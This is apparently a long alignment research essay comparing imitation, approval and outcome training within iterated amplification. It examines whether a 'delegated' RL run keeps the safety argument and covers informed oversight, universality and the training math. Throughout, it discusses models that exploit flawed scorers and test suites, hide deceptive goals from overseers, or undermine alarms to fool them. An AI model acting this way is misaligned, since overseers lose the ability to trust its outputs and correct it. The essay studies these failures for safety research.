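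Hubinger said that this was an objection to HCH's competitiveness and not to its alignment, and that he favored overseers who see more at once anyway. Dai answered that alignment is trivial if competitiveness doesn't matter, since one could tell every human in the tree to refuse all questions except simple arithmetic. Hubinger accepted the point and said he had meant that real people with careful instructions are more likely to form an uncompetitive system than an unaligned one. That claim is weaker than his original one, and it does little to help an overseer who is tempted to delegate to RL because the team is too slow.

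Saunders was more worried about the problems that imitation might not solve at all. One is finding better ways to split up tasks than people already know. He didn't see how to find them without some search for what the overseer approves of. He preferred to use imitation wherever a problem can be split up and solved without search, and approval only where necessary.

He also pointed out that restrictions can make approval training safer. Automatic checks can discard every answer outside a class that people have defined as safe, such as direct quotations from a human-written text. A skeptical judge can quickly reject anything they don't understand. An approval-trained model that can only pick quotations has few exploits available, and fewer than a perfect imitator of a team that searches freely has.

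### A robot that can only fail

The case for imitation has so far assumed that the model could copy its teacher if training went well. Christiano disputed this assumption in *Against mimicry*, a post from his AI control blog that appears on Arbital. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does.

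The person never stacks slowly, so the only behavior the two have in common is failure. Write p(x) for the probability that the person does x and q(x) for the probability that the robot does. One way to measure the mismatch is

KL(robot‖person) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

A robot that always fails has q(fail) = 1, and p(fail) is 0.05, so the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A robot that stacks slowly even once in a million tries puts probability on something with p = 0, so its divergence is infinite. The robot that fails every time is therefore the best imitation by this measure. It also has the best chance of doing what the person does on a given trial, 5% compared with 0% for a robot that always stacks slowly.

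The direction of the measure matters here. Ordinary supervised training on demonstrations minimizes KL(person‖robot), which gives no guidance in this case because it is infinite for everything the robot can do. It is infinite because the person usually does something that the robot never does. If the robot could manage a fast stack once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be 6.36 nats if it failed on all its other tries, and 6.51 if it failed 5% of the time and stacked slowly otherwise. Failing would still score slightly better than stacking slowly.

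The person wants the robot to succeed slowly, but never demonstrates a slow success. Christiano concluded that in practice nobody gets the guarantee that "the agent won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want it. A limited imitator can't match its target exactly, so its behavior depends on how it approximates the target. He thought that falling back on maximization was sensible, and the only response that people really understood. For instance, the imitator could maximize a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior.

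Iterated amplification creates this mismatch by design, because the teacher is always stronger than the student. Hᴬ might write the merging step with a compact algorithm that A⁺ can't reliably reproduce. A⁺ could write a longer, plainer version that works, but Hᴬ never writes that version, so imitation training does little to move A⁺ toward it. A⁺ may instead produce faulty copies of the compact version. In approval training, the plainer version gets a good rating.

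According to Dai's summary of an email discussion from 2019, Christiano moved from imitation to approval because amplification can take the overseer beyond anything the student can represent. Getting as close as possible to HCH then no longer gives good results, unless "close" is defined in a rather sophisticated way. Ought, a research organization that tested whether human participants can split up hard questions, also moved toward approval. Saunders added that approval-based schemes are easier to test with people, partly because of the size of the trees that tasks require, and partly because experimenters can use experts who know the whole tree.

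Neither reason is about safety. Saunders still needed to give the others a full argument that approval training wouldn't fail, and by Dai's account nobody had given one. Dai suggested keeping imitation and having the overseer simplify its work, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer could raise the difficulty step by step and lower it whenever the model stopped learning.

Christiano had earlier worked out a scheme of this type in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human, Hugh, and an AI system, Arthur, each attempt a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses whose attempt is whose. Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will take for Arthur's. Arthur's training rewards attempts that Eva takes for Hugh's. In the block-stacking case, Hugh could slow down to ten seconds, and a human would then be demonstrating slow success. The scheme fails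 if Hugh and Arthur have no method in common, for example if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl.

Christiano emphasized that neither AI system in this game optimizes for consequences in the world, since Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task. But Arthur does maximize a payoff, which is +1 when Eva guesses wrong and −1 when she guesses right. The target is still resemblance, but Eva acts as a scorer and can have flaws, so this form of imitation loses the advantage of having no scorer to exploit.

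### Whether imitators are safe

Recent work defends imitation more strongly. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitation learner will probably not gain total control over humanity and then let everyone die, because it will probably imitate humans well. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would let everyone die if they did, so an AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell from one.

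Most of the paper answers six arguments to the contrary. One is that "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator might learn to pursue goals optimally, by any means. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to account for all its training data, and that even very thorough human effort doesn't resemble taking over the world as a precaution. They contrast this with RL, where people sometimes object that an AI smart enough to take over the world would be smart enough to know what we want. A reinforcement learner may have that knowledge but still selects its actions for reward, whereas the knowledge does help with an imitator because its training selects for telling human behavior from other behavior.

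Another of the six is about deceptive alignment, in which a network contains an agent with its own goals that imitates well during training and waits for deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper behind this worry took its examples from RL. In an imitator, they argue, one part of the network must already compute what a human would do, so the hidden agent's only job during training is to let that answer through, and "a rock could do that". Training would then tend to replace the agent with something simpler or put it to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive.

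Their argument transfers only partly to iterated amplification, because A⁺ imitates Hᴬ, and after many rounds Hᴬ stands in for a huge organization. What single humans have done in the past is weak evidence about what three million years of coordinated work would do. Their argument also sets a very high threshold for harm, human extinction. A⁺ could copy a bug, or write useless programs because it can't match its teacher, and still count as safe in their sense, as does the block-stacking robot.

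### RL as the source of ruthless goals

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, draws a similar line based on where an AI gets its abilities. Random actions don't build companies or prove theorems, so an AI that can do these things must have some way of finding the right actions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he sees only two explanations that work. Either the AI does what skilled humans would do, or it searches for whatever achieves an objective, as RL and planning algorithms do. He calls the search methods "ruthless-ifiers" and argues that enough of this optimization turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

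Byrnes thinks that language models get most of their abilities from imitation, during pretraining on human text. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates this with guessed probabilities that a model gives a correct proof of a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ for a random network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL on human or AI ratings, and 30% after outcome training as well. On these numbers, pretraining contributes 47 of about 49.5 factors of ten, or 95%, slightly less than the 99% he gives elsewhere in the essay. A user, however, would mostly notice that RL had made the model 300 times as likely to succeed. Neither comparison shows which stage of training determines what the model aims at.

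In the same essay, Byrnes distinguishes approval training from outcome training. He divides a pretrained model's behavior into nice behavior that stays nice, nice behavior that turns treacherous when an opportunity comes up, and everything else, such as grumpiness and incoherence. Approval training, which is RL on ratings, removes most of the third kind. It doesn't change the ratio between the first two, because raters can't tell them apart. Outcome training selects for success by any means, so he expects it to make the treacherous kind relatively more common. His reasons are partly theoretical and partly based on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. He sketches these proportions and has not measured them.

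If Byrnes is right, an approval-trained A⁺ in the distillation step keeps roughly the balance of good and bad intentions it started with, while R gets worse. That holds only if approval training changes the model fairly little. Byrnes describes post-training as a choice among behaviors learned in pretraining, but he warns that this could stop being true as RL scales up.

In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one reader put the chance at over 50% that developers will keep their AIs nice by mixing further character training into the RL. Byrnes replied that character training works because the model is still close to human text, where a promise to be honest is usually followed by honesty. The further the weights drift, the less reason there is to expect the same of the model. Developers could instead have a fixed AI judge rate the model's behavior. But strong optimization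 for the judge's ratings will produce behavior that fools the judge, and weak optimization, as under a KL penalty, will eventually fail to pull a drifting model back. Approval-trained distillation has the same problem, except that its judge gets new helpers every round.

Another reader expected equally capable AIs to do the judging and doubted that cheating would be worthwhile. If a model can rarely cheat unnoticed and the penalty for getting caught is high, following the rules may earn more reward than constantly looking for chances to break them. Keeping up a pretense also takes effort, though Byrnes thinks it takes very little, since people switch easily between discussing a TV show's plot and discussing its actors. Whether cheating is worthwhile probably depends on how often the scorer misses it, which can differ a lot between tests and careful overseers.

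A third reader brought up Deep Blue, the chess computer, which gave no weight to human welfare but never tried to win by means outside the game. Byrnes doesn't object to ruthless optimizers that play chess or design chips. He worries about AIs that can run companies or found new sciences unaided. A specialist that writes calendar programs seems closer to the chess computer, so his argument doesn't count against every delegated run. But R usually starts from a general language model, which contains knowledge about much more than calendars.

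Liron, a pessimist about AI, became a little less worried after using the coding agent Claude Code. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he said he was giving up the idea that any task would drive an AI to extreme optimization, because the agent did long pieces of work and then stopped and waited for instructions. Byrnes answered that he mainly fears a future kind of AI with a different disposition. He may be right, but his most alarming conclusions are then about systems quite unlike either A⁺ or R.

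### Whether "RL" predicts anything

Some researchers reject this distinction because "RL" covers too many methods. Porby, a writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that one can set up RL so that its updates match those of supervised learning. For instance, if the reward is how well the model predicts the next word of a human text, RL becomes an indirect form of imitation training.

Porby prefers to ask how tightly the training target constrains the optimizer. Suppose a simulated two-legged robot gets a reward only when it has climbed a mountain 15 kilometers away. If training succeeds at all, the robot may have learned to walk, or to exploit a fault in the simulated physics and launch itself across the landscape. If it instead gets a detailed reward for the position of each toe at every step, far fewer solutions remain. Rewards as sparse as the first one almost never work in practice without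 other guidance, so practical RL tends to be more constrained than it sounds.

Byrnes agrees about the extremes but thinks some cases between them are dangerous. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, has enough structure to train well, yet nobody can work out from its code which chess strategies it will use. Byrnes thinks RL is distinctive because its outputs can be better or worse, but nobody can say, even afterwards, what the right output would have been. The system has to explore, which makes the result harder to predict.

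By that definition, approval training is RL, but imitating Hᴬ is not, because Hᴬ supplies the right output for every question. Approval training and outcome training differ on Porby's question, because an overseer that reads and understands the code constrains A⁺ more than a test suite constrains R.

### Where approval training falls

If the argument for distillation is that A⁺ is trained to do what a team of humans would do, then approval training belongs in the same category as the delegated run, and so do most of Christiano's own versions of the scheme. Better ratings make exploits rarer but don't change the training target.

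Approval training sits somewhere between imitation and outcome training in how easily it finds exploits. Asked about the dangers of RL, Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, named two kinds to avoid. One teaches a model strategies that people wouldn't think of or can't follow. The other rewards outcomes in a way that the model can exploit, and often does. He was much less concerned about RL in which a person reviews everything the model did and rates how good it seems, without using outcomes. There he expected milder faults, such as flattery, or lying when it slightly improves the rating. He also warned against avoiding RL regardless of the tradeoffs, because a model trained with less of it may need to be smarter to be equally useful, and smarter models have their own risks.

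One of Hubinger's footnotes describes a mixed design in which developers first train an approximation of HCH by imitation, then use RL to train a separate model to maximize that overseer's approval. The second model can still exploit the overseer's mistakes. But the overseer's advisers are imitators, not approval maximizers, so the alternating tree never forms. This design closely resembles a delegated run in which the overseer picks its own ratings as the scorer. If HCH is safe, such a run may be safer than the ordinary approval-trained loop, even though the loop counts as distillation.

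Imitation is only as safe as what the model imitates. A commenter in the discussion with porby asked why anyone would expect a model to be safer for imitating an RL-trained one. In iterated amplification, the same question applies once Hᴬ consults R, even if the distillation step itself involves no score. If Hᴬ consults R in every round, perfect imitation leads to a tree in which humans consult outcome maximizers, rather than to HCH.

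## Whether the safety argument for distillation covers a delegated run

Christiano's case for the safety of iterated amplification is an induction over rounds. If the overseer is benign and training works as intended, the model it trains is benign. If that model is benign and amplification works as intended, a person working with many copies of it is benign too, and can serve as the next overseer. The first overseer is a trusted person, so every later model should also be benign. In his 2017 outline, Christiano said he had not formalized this argument. He thought the strategy had perhaps as much as a 50% chance of eventually producing benign agents as capable as the best RL agents.

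In practice, "benign" means benign with high probability, and errors can build up from round to round. Suppose each copy of A goes wrong 1% of the time, and Hᴬ consults ten copies and goes wrong if any of them does. Hᴬ then fails 9.6% of the time. If A⁺ inherits that rate and the next overseer consults ten copies of A⁺, it fails 63% of the time. Christiano responded by requiring amplification to reduce errors as well as avoid adding them. One of his later proposals runs each safety check three times and takes a majority vote. If each run fails independently once in 1,000 tries, the vote fails about three times in a million. But voting doesn't help against an input that makes every copy fail in the same way, and a search for high scores tends to find such inputs.

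### Five premises

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, lists three key assumptions. Two of them concern amplification, and the critique has no real objection to distillation, because it considers whether that step works to be mostly an empirical question. A delegated run doesn't change how a person splits up a problem, but it does change how the models that the person consults are trained. The phrase "training works as intended" therefore needs unpacking. It covers at least five premises:

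1. The overseer is aligned, so its demonstrations or ratings reflect what its users want.
2. The overseer is stronger than the model in training.
3. The overseer can see enough of the model's reasoning to judge it, which Christiano calls informed oversight.
4. Training is gradual, so there is always an overseer strong enough for the current model.
5. The model stays benign on inputs unlike the ones it trained on.

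Christiano gave the second and third as the main reasons to hope that a learner won't successfully attack its own reward. The fourth comes from Hubinger, who expects models to change slowly enough during training that an amplified version of some earlier model can oversee the current one. In 2017, Christiano called the fifth the largest technical uncertainty in the scheme.

### Informed oversight

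Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an overseer smarter than the model can still give bad ratings. Suppose an overseer with utility function U gives each output y a reward B(y). If B(y) estimates U(y) so well that the model can't predict the errors, then maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing U, given what the model can predict. But the model may predict some errors even if the overseer is smarter, because the model's computation can contain facts that the overseer lacks.

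Christiano gives the example of plagiarism, where a model that is supposed to create something original might copy an obscure work. The overseer may be a better critic than the model, but it can't compare the result with everything ever published. If the model looked the work up in an external memory, the overseer can check what it looked at, but there is no such record if the work is memorized in the model's weights.

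Dai asked why the overseer couldn't give low ratings to anything it didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an overseer that rejects them gives up a lot of useful behavior. More rounds of amplification may not help, because by the time the overseer understands those actions, the model will be capable of more sophisticated ones.

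Dai then suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had come up with the idea itself. The overseer would sometimes miss a bad consequence, but it would also do so when making its own decisions. Christiano thought the cases were different, because an overseer that works out a sophisticated decision knows why the decision works. He made an exception for decisions that the overseer found by luck or by running a very powerful search, and said that "really powerful searches are scary for the same reason".

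Dai assumed that the overseer gives an action a high rating only if it can itself foresee good consequences, a rule that a later training method called MONA also uses. Christiano also worried about overseers that rate actions in hindsight. In his example, someone wants an AI to protect them from attack and rewards it when no attack seems to have happened. The AI looks for actions that will lead the person to conclude there was no attack, such as undermining the alarms. A delegated run for network security would have the same flaw if it were scored by the number of alarms.

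Christiano said that with supervised learning, informed oversight would no longer be needed to get the training target right, but would still be needed to make sure the model wasn't pursuing something else internally. He kept RL in the plan because he didn't see how a purely supervised scheme could compete, unless RL turned out to add nothing. Dai found this puzzling. People normally use RL when they have no demonstrations, when ratings are easier to collect than demonstrations, or when they want to outdo the demonstrator. In iterated amplification, Hᴬ can already demonstrate answers at the level the model should reach. Wanting to outdo the demonstrator is, however, a natural reason to commission R.

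### The premises under each kind of training

Imitation, approval and outcome training rely on the five premises to different extents:

| Premise | Imitation training | Approval training | Outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned overseer | Shapes every demonstration | Shapes every rating | Shapes only the choice of scorer |
| Stronger overseer | True of the system imitated, but A⁺ may surpass it | Plausible at first, but A⁺ may surpass it | Nothing ensures it |
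| Informed oversight | Needed to detect hidden goals | Needed for honest ratings and to detect hidden goals | Absent from the reward, and still needed to detect hidden goals |
| Gradual training | Plausible, one round at a time | Plausible, one round at a time | Depends on the length of the run |
| Benign on unfamiliar inputs | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Imitation doesn't fully guarantee the second premise. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers a scheme in which the overseer inspects the model every time the imitation target changes, so the overseer is at least as strong as any system the model has learned to imitate. But the model may become stronger than those systems if it learns to do their work in a more compressed form, which it must do for training to be competitive. Even a stronger overseer could miss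 deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

Approval training makes the third premise harder to defend, because it rewards a model for fooling H. Hubinger expects such a model could be more likely to hide facts from the overseer, or to obscure its internal workings if the overseer inspects them. But he also says that a model that has learned to give H more helpful information may make the amplified system a better overseer.

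*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates several alignment methods by how likely the main system is to exploit the models that help train or check it. It rates imitative amplification as medium risk because the main system has a low incentive to exploit those models but a high ability to do so. It rates RL on a learned reward as high risk because the incentive is high, though the ability is only medium. These ratings are subjective, but they fit the table, in which imitation removes a reason to exploit the overseer without making the overseer hard to exploit.

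None of the three methods ensures that the last premise holds. Developers can add a penalty for unacceptable behavior to the training objective, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer applies when the inputs change. A⁺ or R might behave well on thousands of calendar questions and badly on the first one about a bank account.

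### What a delegated run takes away

In Christiano's induction, a model can be trusted because a trusted overseer judges its behavior during training. In the calendar example, only the tests assign rewards, so the overseer's judgment of R's behavior plays no part in R's training. An aligned overseer that writes careless tests will therefore train R to satisfy them.

Hubinger describes a similar gap. When a model creates other models, a guarantee about the first doesn't automatically extend to the ones it finds or trains. He calls this the problem of "forwarding" safety guarantees and says it arises in every scheme for making sure that models have the goals their developers intended. An overseer that launches RL faces the same problem, because its own good intentions don't determine what R has learned.

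R may also become more capable than the overseer. In Christiano's outline, a distilled model's abilities are roughly the overlap between what the overseer can do and what the RL algorithm can learn. When a test suite provides the reward, the overseer's abilities no longer limit the model's. The suite can reward a scheduling trick that nobody on the team would have thought of or even recognized. The main reason to delegate is to get results that Hᴬ couldn't produce, so a successful run tends to undermine the premise that the overseer is stronger.

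Christiano noted that the overseer can carry out an action and observe its short-term consequences before rating it. Any data that could go into training can instead go to the overseer as evidence. Hᴬ could therefore partly fix the problem by rating each program after reading it along with its test results. This puts the overseer's judgment back into the reward, but it also turns the delegated run into approval training. It takes more work, and R gets no reward for a trick that Hᴬ can't tell from an exploit.

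Dai raised a different worry with Hubinger about the premise of gradual training. Christiano hoped that an overseer could watch the model think and notice when it was planning an attack. But suppose the model is thinking about something unrelated and happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training rewards that line of thought and makes it more common. The optimization behind the attack comes from the training process, so the model contains no plan for the overseer to find.

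Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern and proposed inspecting the model's history as well as the finished model. If developers save checkpoints during training, the overseer can search for the last one it can vouch for and restart from there. With 1,000 checkpoints, a binary search needs about ten inspections, as long as oversight doesn't start working again after it has failed. Hᴬ could do this for a delegated run too, if it keeps R's checkpoints and understands them well enough to inspect them.

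Dai doubted that training would always be so slow. People sometimes see where a process is heading and skip to the end, and a future training algorithm might do the same. He also pointed out that the overseer isn't very capable in the early rounds, so a moderately clever training process might outwit it. Hubinger would rely on humans with good interpretability tools at that stage. He hadn't yet worked out what "looking for attacks" would involve, and called it a very open question.

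Hubinger and Dai had different schemes in mind. Hubinger wanted to train the model's answers by imitation and use a separate oversight signal to check that the model was transparent. Dai was much more optimistic about this than about using RL for both, which he took to be Christiano's plan. Hubinger shared Dai's skepticism about giving up imitation. He also thought a separate transparency check would help even if RL trained the answers, because a high score would show that the overseer liked an answer, and the check could help rule out that the model had tricked the overseer.

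An overseer could add such a check to a delegated run, even one scored entirely by tests, and discard or retrain any R that failed, without feeding the result back into the reward. Hubinger had doubts about using transparency purely as a filter, because he expected transparency to be hard enough to achieve that models would need to be trained for it. But that training brings back the problem of a model that learns to satisfy the check.

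### Heuristics that happen to work

These objections to the delegated run would be stronger if distillation itself satisfied the safety argument's premises, but a discussion about molecules suggests that it often wouldn't. The discussion began with the claim that the subtasks in an amplified system shouldn't be much harder to learn than the task itself. A commenter gave the counterexample of predicting some property of a molecule. If the overseer knows quantum mechanics, one subtask is to simulate the molecule, which a network would find much harder to learn than the property. If the overseer doesn't know quantum mechanics, the team has to invent it.

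Christiano replied that the team doesn't need quantum mechanics to make predictions. It only has to find whatever structure lets the learner predict well, and sometimes this structure will be opaque. He said that in those cases "we need to make a safety argument about" a "heuristic without internal structure that happens to work", but he didn't supply the argument.

The commenter then proposed something very close to a delegated run. If opaque structures turn up anyway, the overseer could train auxiliary models directly in each round, using measurements of real molecules and any transparency methods it likes, and consult them in the next round. Christiano said that things could end up looking this way, though he thought there were more natural ways to do it. For this to work, he said, amplification would probably have to be able to reproduce or verify most of what the auxiliary model does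 implicitly, because informed oversight would otherwise fail. He expected opaque heuristics to come both from machine learning and from trial and error within the amplified system, and in either case someone would have to confirm that they were safe.

This exchange is evidence against a sharp distinction between the two procedures, because Christiano applied the same condition to a heuristic that the team stumbles on and to one that a commissioned model learns. Another comment in the discussion calls searching for ways of splitting up tasks that do well empirically "scary business", because it brings back all the normal problems of machine learning. But accepting a delegated model under a condition doesn't show that a model trained on outcomes meets that condition. A team that finds a heuristic by trial and error at least has a record of what it tried.

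Hubinger reached a similar conclusion about imitation. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, he considered a model whose only guarantee is that it behaves much like Bob, a person everyone trusts. He called it "clearly not a safe model to amplify" and thought it probably wasn't even safe to train. Such a model may have a different goal that happens to produce Bob-like behavior during training. Amplification would then consult thousands of copies of it, so the next round's overseer would consist mostly of this model rather than Bob. A low imitation loss is therefore not enough to prove the inductive step in the safety argument.

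Hubinger hoped to solve this by working out which kinds of imitators are safe and steering training towards them. A model whose objective is to imitate Bob as well as possible might try to acquire more computing power to do so. He argued that a model whose objective concerns only its own outputs, and not the state of the world, wouldn't have this problem. He thought approval-directed agents could have the same advantage, though human approval isn't a very good objective. Outcome training fits this argument less well, since a measured result is an event in the world. A run that scores finished programs is a borderline case, because a program's text determines its test results as long as the program can't tamper with the testing system.

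### Where the search happens

Even if both procedures can produce unsafe heuristics, it matters how extensively each one searches for them. Dai raised this with Christiano in 2019, after learning why Christiano and Ought preferred RL to imitation. As in his discussion with Saunders, he worried that long enough training would find flaws in the overseer's ratings. Several experiments had successfully trained agents on learned reward functions, in tasks including Atari games and simulated motor control. Dai suspected that limited computation had kept the training from finding such flaws, and he didn't want to rely on that limit.

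Christiano mentioned a KL penalty as one way to limit the search, but his larger point was that the flaws need fixing anyway. Searching many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good algorithm, and a competitive system has to be able to use it after training too. Amplification also optimizes without RL, by amplifying the optimization that individual humans do. An insecure overseer would have problems in both cases.

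Dai answered that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer. The overseer knows about the particular situation, so it can decide how many candidates to test and how to avoid generating one that might trigger a flaw in the evaluation. RL training's search is "dumb" by comparison, because the designer has to choose its safety limits in advance and apply them to every situation.

Suppose that one in every 1,000 candidate programs exploits a weak test suite. An overseer that knows the suite is weak might compare only four candidates, which gives a 0.4% chance that an exploit is among them. It might compare 10,000 candidates for another program that has thorough tests. An RL run with one setting for the whole batch might in effect compare 10,000 candidates in both cases, and those tested against the weak suite would then almost certainly include an exploit.

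Dai's argument shows that the same scorer can be more or less dangerous depending on who controls the search. This applies to approval-based distillation as well as delegation, because the overseer doesn't steer the search in either. Delegation has a small advantage, since Hᴬ can choose a different scorer and training length for each subtask, but Hᴬ doesn't steer the search once the run has started.

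Christiano's argument shows that a secure overseer would be needed even without RL. Adding RL could still be harmful, because training may search much harder than the team would. He mostly hoped to fix the flaws through "security amplification", a plan to make an amplified system harder to fool than the people in it. Dai worried about flaws that the team would introduce itself, since splitting up a task is like writing a program and can go wrong in the same ways. Christiano concedes that the plan removes only vulnerabilities that come from the humans and leaves those that come from the learning process. R's vulnerabilities would come from the learning process.

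### Ramanujan and the limits of checking

Christiano's most ambitious attempt to secure informed oversight is ascription universality. Roughly, an overseer has this property if it knows everything the model knows. A model doesn't come with a list of its beliefs, so someone has to ascribe beliefs to it. For instance, one can watch a chess program's moves, assume that it is trying to win, and infer which positions it considers good. *Towards formalizing universality* requires the overseer's beliefs to be better than any that could reasonably be ascribed to the model.

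He defines "better" from the standpoint of an observer. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ the overseer's, and 𝔼² the ones ascribed to the model. The overseer dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

For example, let X be 1 if a suspicious line in R's program uploads people's calendars, and 0 otherwise. The observer learns that the overseer's estimate of the chance is 5%, while the estimate implicit in R's internal workings is 90%. If the overseer dominates R, the observer's own estimate should still be 5%. A move towards 90% would mean that R contains information the overseer has missed.

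Domination would be enough for approval training. If the overseer rates each action by how good it expects the action to be, and the model picks the highest-rated action, then an observer who always trusts the overseer over the model will also expect that action to be the best available. The argument assumes that the model really does pick the highest-rated action and that its inputs resemble those in training.

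It is far from obvious whether a team of humans could have this property. Alex Zhu asked whether HCH could dominate an AI theorem prover that reasoned like Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician famous for unexplained flashes of insight. Other mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's claims by explicit reasoning, but Zhu doubted that explicit reasoning could also reproduce the intuitions that led to them.

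One story about Ramanujan involves a street with houses numbered from 1 to N, and a house n such that the numbers on either side of it have the same sum. Anyone can check that house 204 on a street of 288 houses is a solution, since both sides add up to 20,706. Ramanujan is supposed to have seen immediately that a continued fraction gives all the solutions. The condition is n² = N(N + 1)/2, which becomes

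(2N + 1)² − 8n² = 1

This is a case of Pell's equation, and continued fractions are the standard way to solve it. A commenter on Zhu's post used this to argue that the flashes are exaggerated, since an experienced mathematician could make the reduction within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. If so, the example is weaker evidence against HCH than it looks. But a trained network may still have useful intuitions that nobody has worked out step by step.

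Christiano replied that a universal overseer may use an intuition simply because it works. If a process P has produced many claims that turned out to be true, the overseer can reasonably infer that P outputs true statements, without having to rediscover P's methods. The problem arises when P's internal workings contain further facts that the overseer can't check. For example, P might be producing true statements to earn trust that it will later exploit. A universal overseer would have to know whether P was doing this, even though P's statements would look the same either way.

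A commenter worried that "P outputs true statements only when I can check" might be nearly as probable as "P outputs true statements", which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on such judgments many times. Christiano didn't see why the two probabilities should be so close. He also thought the less trustworthy version would be catastrophic only if P was optimizing to push the system off course.

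In the delegated run, therefore, passing tests can justify using R's programs without any understanding of how R represents them, but it can't show that R has detected no problems with them. Checking the result is enough when only the result matters, as with the house numbers, but a calendar program can also do things that no test covers.

It is uncertain how much computation an overseer would need to understand what produces a model's results. Christiano hoped that an overseer with slightly more computation than the model could dominate it. Another commenter thought reverse engineering an opaque algorithm might take far more, perhaps even new theory. Under a weaker rule, the overseer would reject anything it couldn't understand within its computation budget. That might be safe, but it would rule out many of the models that make delegation attractive. Christiano's standard is less demanding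 than full reverse engineering, since the overseer only has to know the facts that the model knows. He thought a linear regression probably doesn't know anything its user doesn't, even though running one is much easier than designing the same model by hand.

### Whether universality would cover both models

The definition applies to any computation, so it does not distinguish between distillation and delegation. In practice, Christiano is most interested in computations that train a neural network on some data and then run it on new inputs. A⁺ and R both come from computations like this. If an overseer were universal for both, it would know about any backdoor in R's programs that R knew would work, just as it would for A⁺.

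The overseer has to dominate the training process as well as the finished model. Hubinger, in *nuances with ascription universality*, imagines replacing a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same answers. The table contains no deceptive reasoning, so inspecting its internals would reveal nothing wrong, but its outputs are as harmful as before. He thought distillation could produce something like this if a powerful system did the distilling. RL could mislead R in the same way, by rewarding an exploit that R never recognizes as one. Christiano made the related point that searching through enough computations may turn up one that tricks the overseer, so the overseer should be universal with respect to the whole process, including the search.

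In practice, that may be harder for a delegated run. Christiano's suggestions for real systems include training the overseer's helpers jointly with the model, or letting them share its weights and activations throughout training. These suggestions suit distillation, where A⁺ can start as a copy of A and the overseer already consists largely of copies of A. R, by contrast, may start from a different model and train for a long time on a narrow task. Hᴬ could also start R from A and keep all its checkpoints, but someone would have to arrange this for each run. Christiano didn't think any of his suggestions would achieve universality without further ideas.

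Christiano was more optimistic about agents that design other agents. If a process f has good reasons to think that a new process g will work, an overseer that understands those reasons can trust g on the same grounds. Hᴬ designs the delegated run but trusts R mostly because R scored well. This puts R among the opaque computations that "just work", which worried Christiano much more. A distilled heuristic of the kind he described in the molecule discussion belongs there too.

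Universality would also leave two of the earlier problems open. One is behavior on unfamiliar inputs. A model might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. It never sees them during training, and it may not "know" in any useful sense that it will later act against its users. An overseer that knows everything the model knows could therefore miss the danger. Christiano proposed training the model on descriptions of such situations as well as on real inputs, and A⁺ would need this training as much as R would.

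The other problem is specific to outcome training. If the tests alone determine the reward, an overseer could know that a program contains an exploit and still train R to write more programs like it. Universality protects a delegated run only if the overseer can act on what it knows, by changing the reward, stopping the run or refusing to use R. In approval training, the overseer already acts on what it knows through its ratings.

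No overseer yet has the property. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still listed eliciting a model's latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. For now, an overseer has to judge both A⁺ and R mainly by what they do.

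## A mathematical comparison of the training objectives

Imitation, approval and outcome training all change how likely the model is to give each output. Comparing their objectives shows which terms they share and how often each method would produce an exploit.

This comparison uses one example throughout, with invented numbers. Given a hard scheduling problem, the starting model writes a program that fails with probability 0.7999, an honest solution with probability 0.2, and an exploit with probability 0.0001. A flawed scorer gives these outputs 0, 1 and 1.5, respectively. The exploit's extra half point might come from a speed bonus, since a program that looks up the expected outputs runs faster than one that merges appointments.

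In the formulas, x is an output and r(x) is its score. The output's probability is p(x) under the starting model, q(x) under the model in training, and T(x) under the teacher. E stands for an average.

### Imitation and the policy gradient

Imitation training minimizes the cross-entropy between the teacher and the model:

L = −Σ T(x) ln q(x)

The loss is high when the teacher often gives outputs that are unlikely under the model. It equals the teacher's entropy, which training can't change, plus KL(T‖q), so it is lowest when q matches T exactly. Suppose the overseer writes programs with the same probabilities as the starting model and submits the first one. Exact imitation then leaves the exploit's probability at 0.01%. The score doesn't appear in the loss, so the scorer could give the exploit 1.5 or 1,000 without changing the result.

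RL maximizes the average score, J = Σ q(x) r(x). The standard way to do this is to follow the policy gradient:

∇J = E over x from q of [(r(x) − b) ∇ ln q(x)]

This is the REINFORCE update again, except for b, a baseline (usually the average score) that reduces noise without changing the average direction. The imitation update has a similar form:

−∇L = E over x from T of [∇ ln q(x)]

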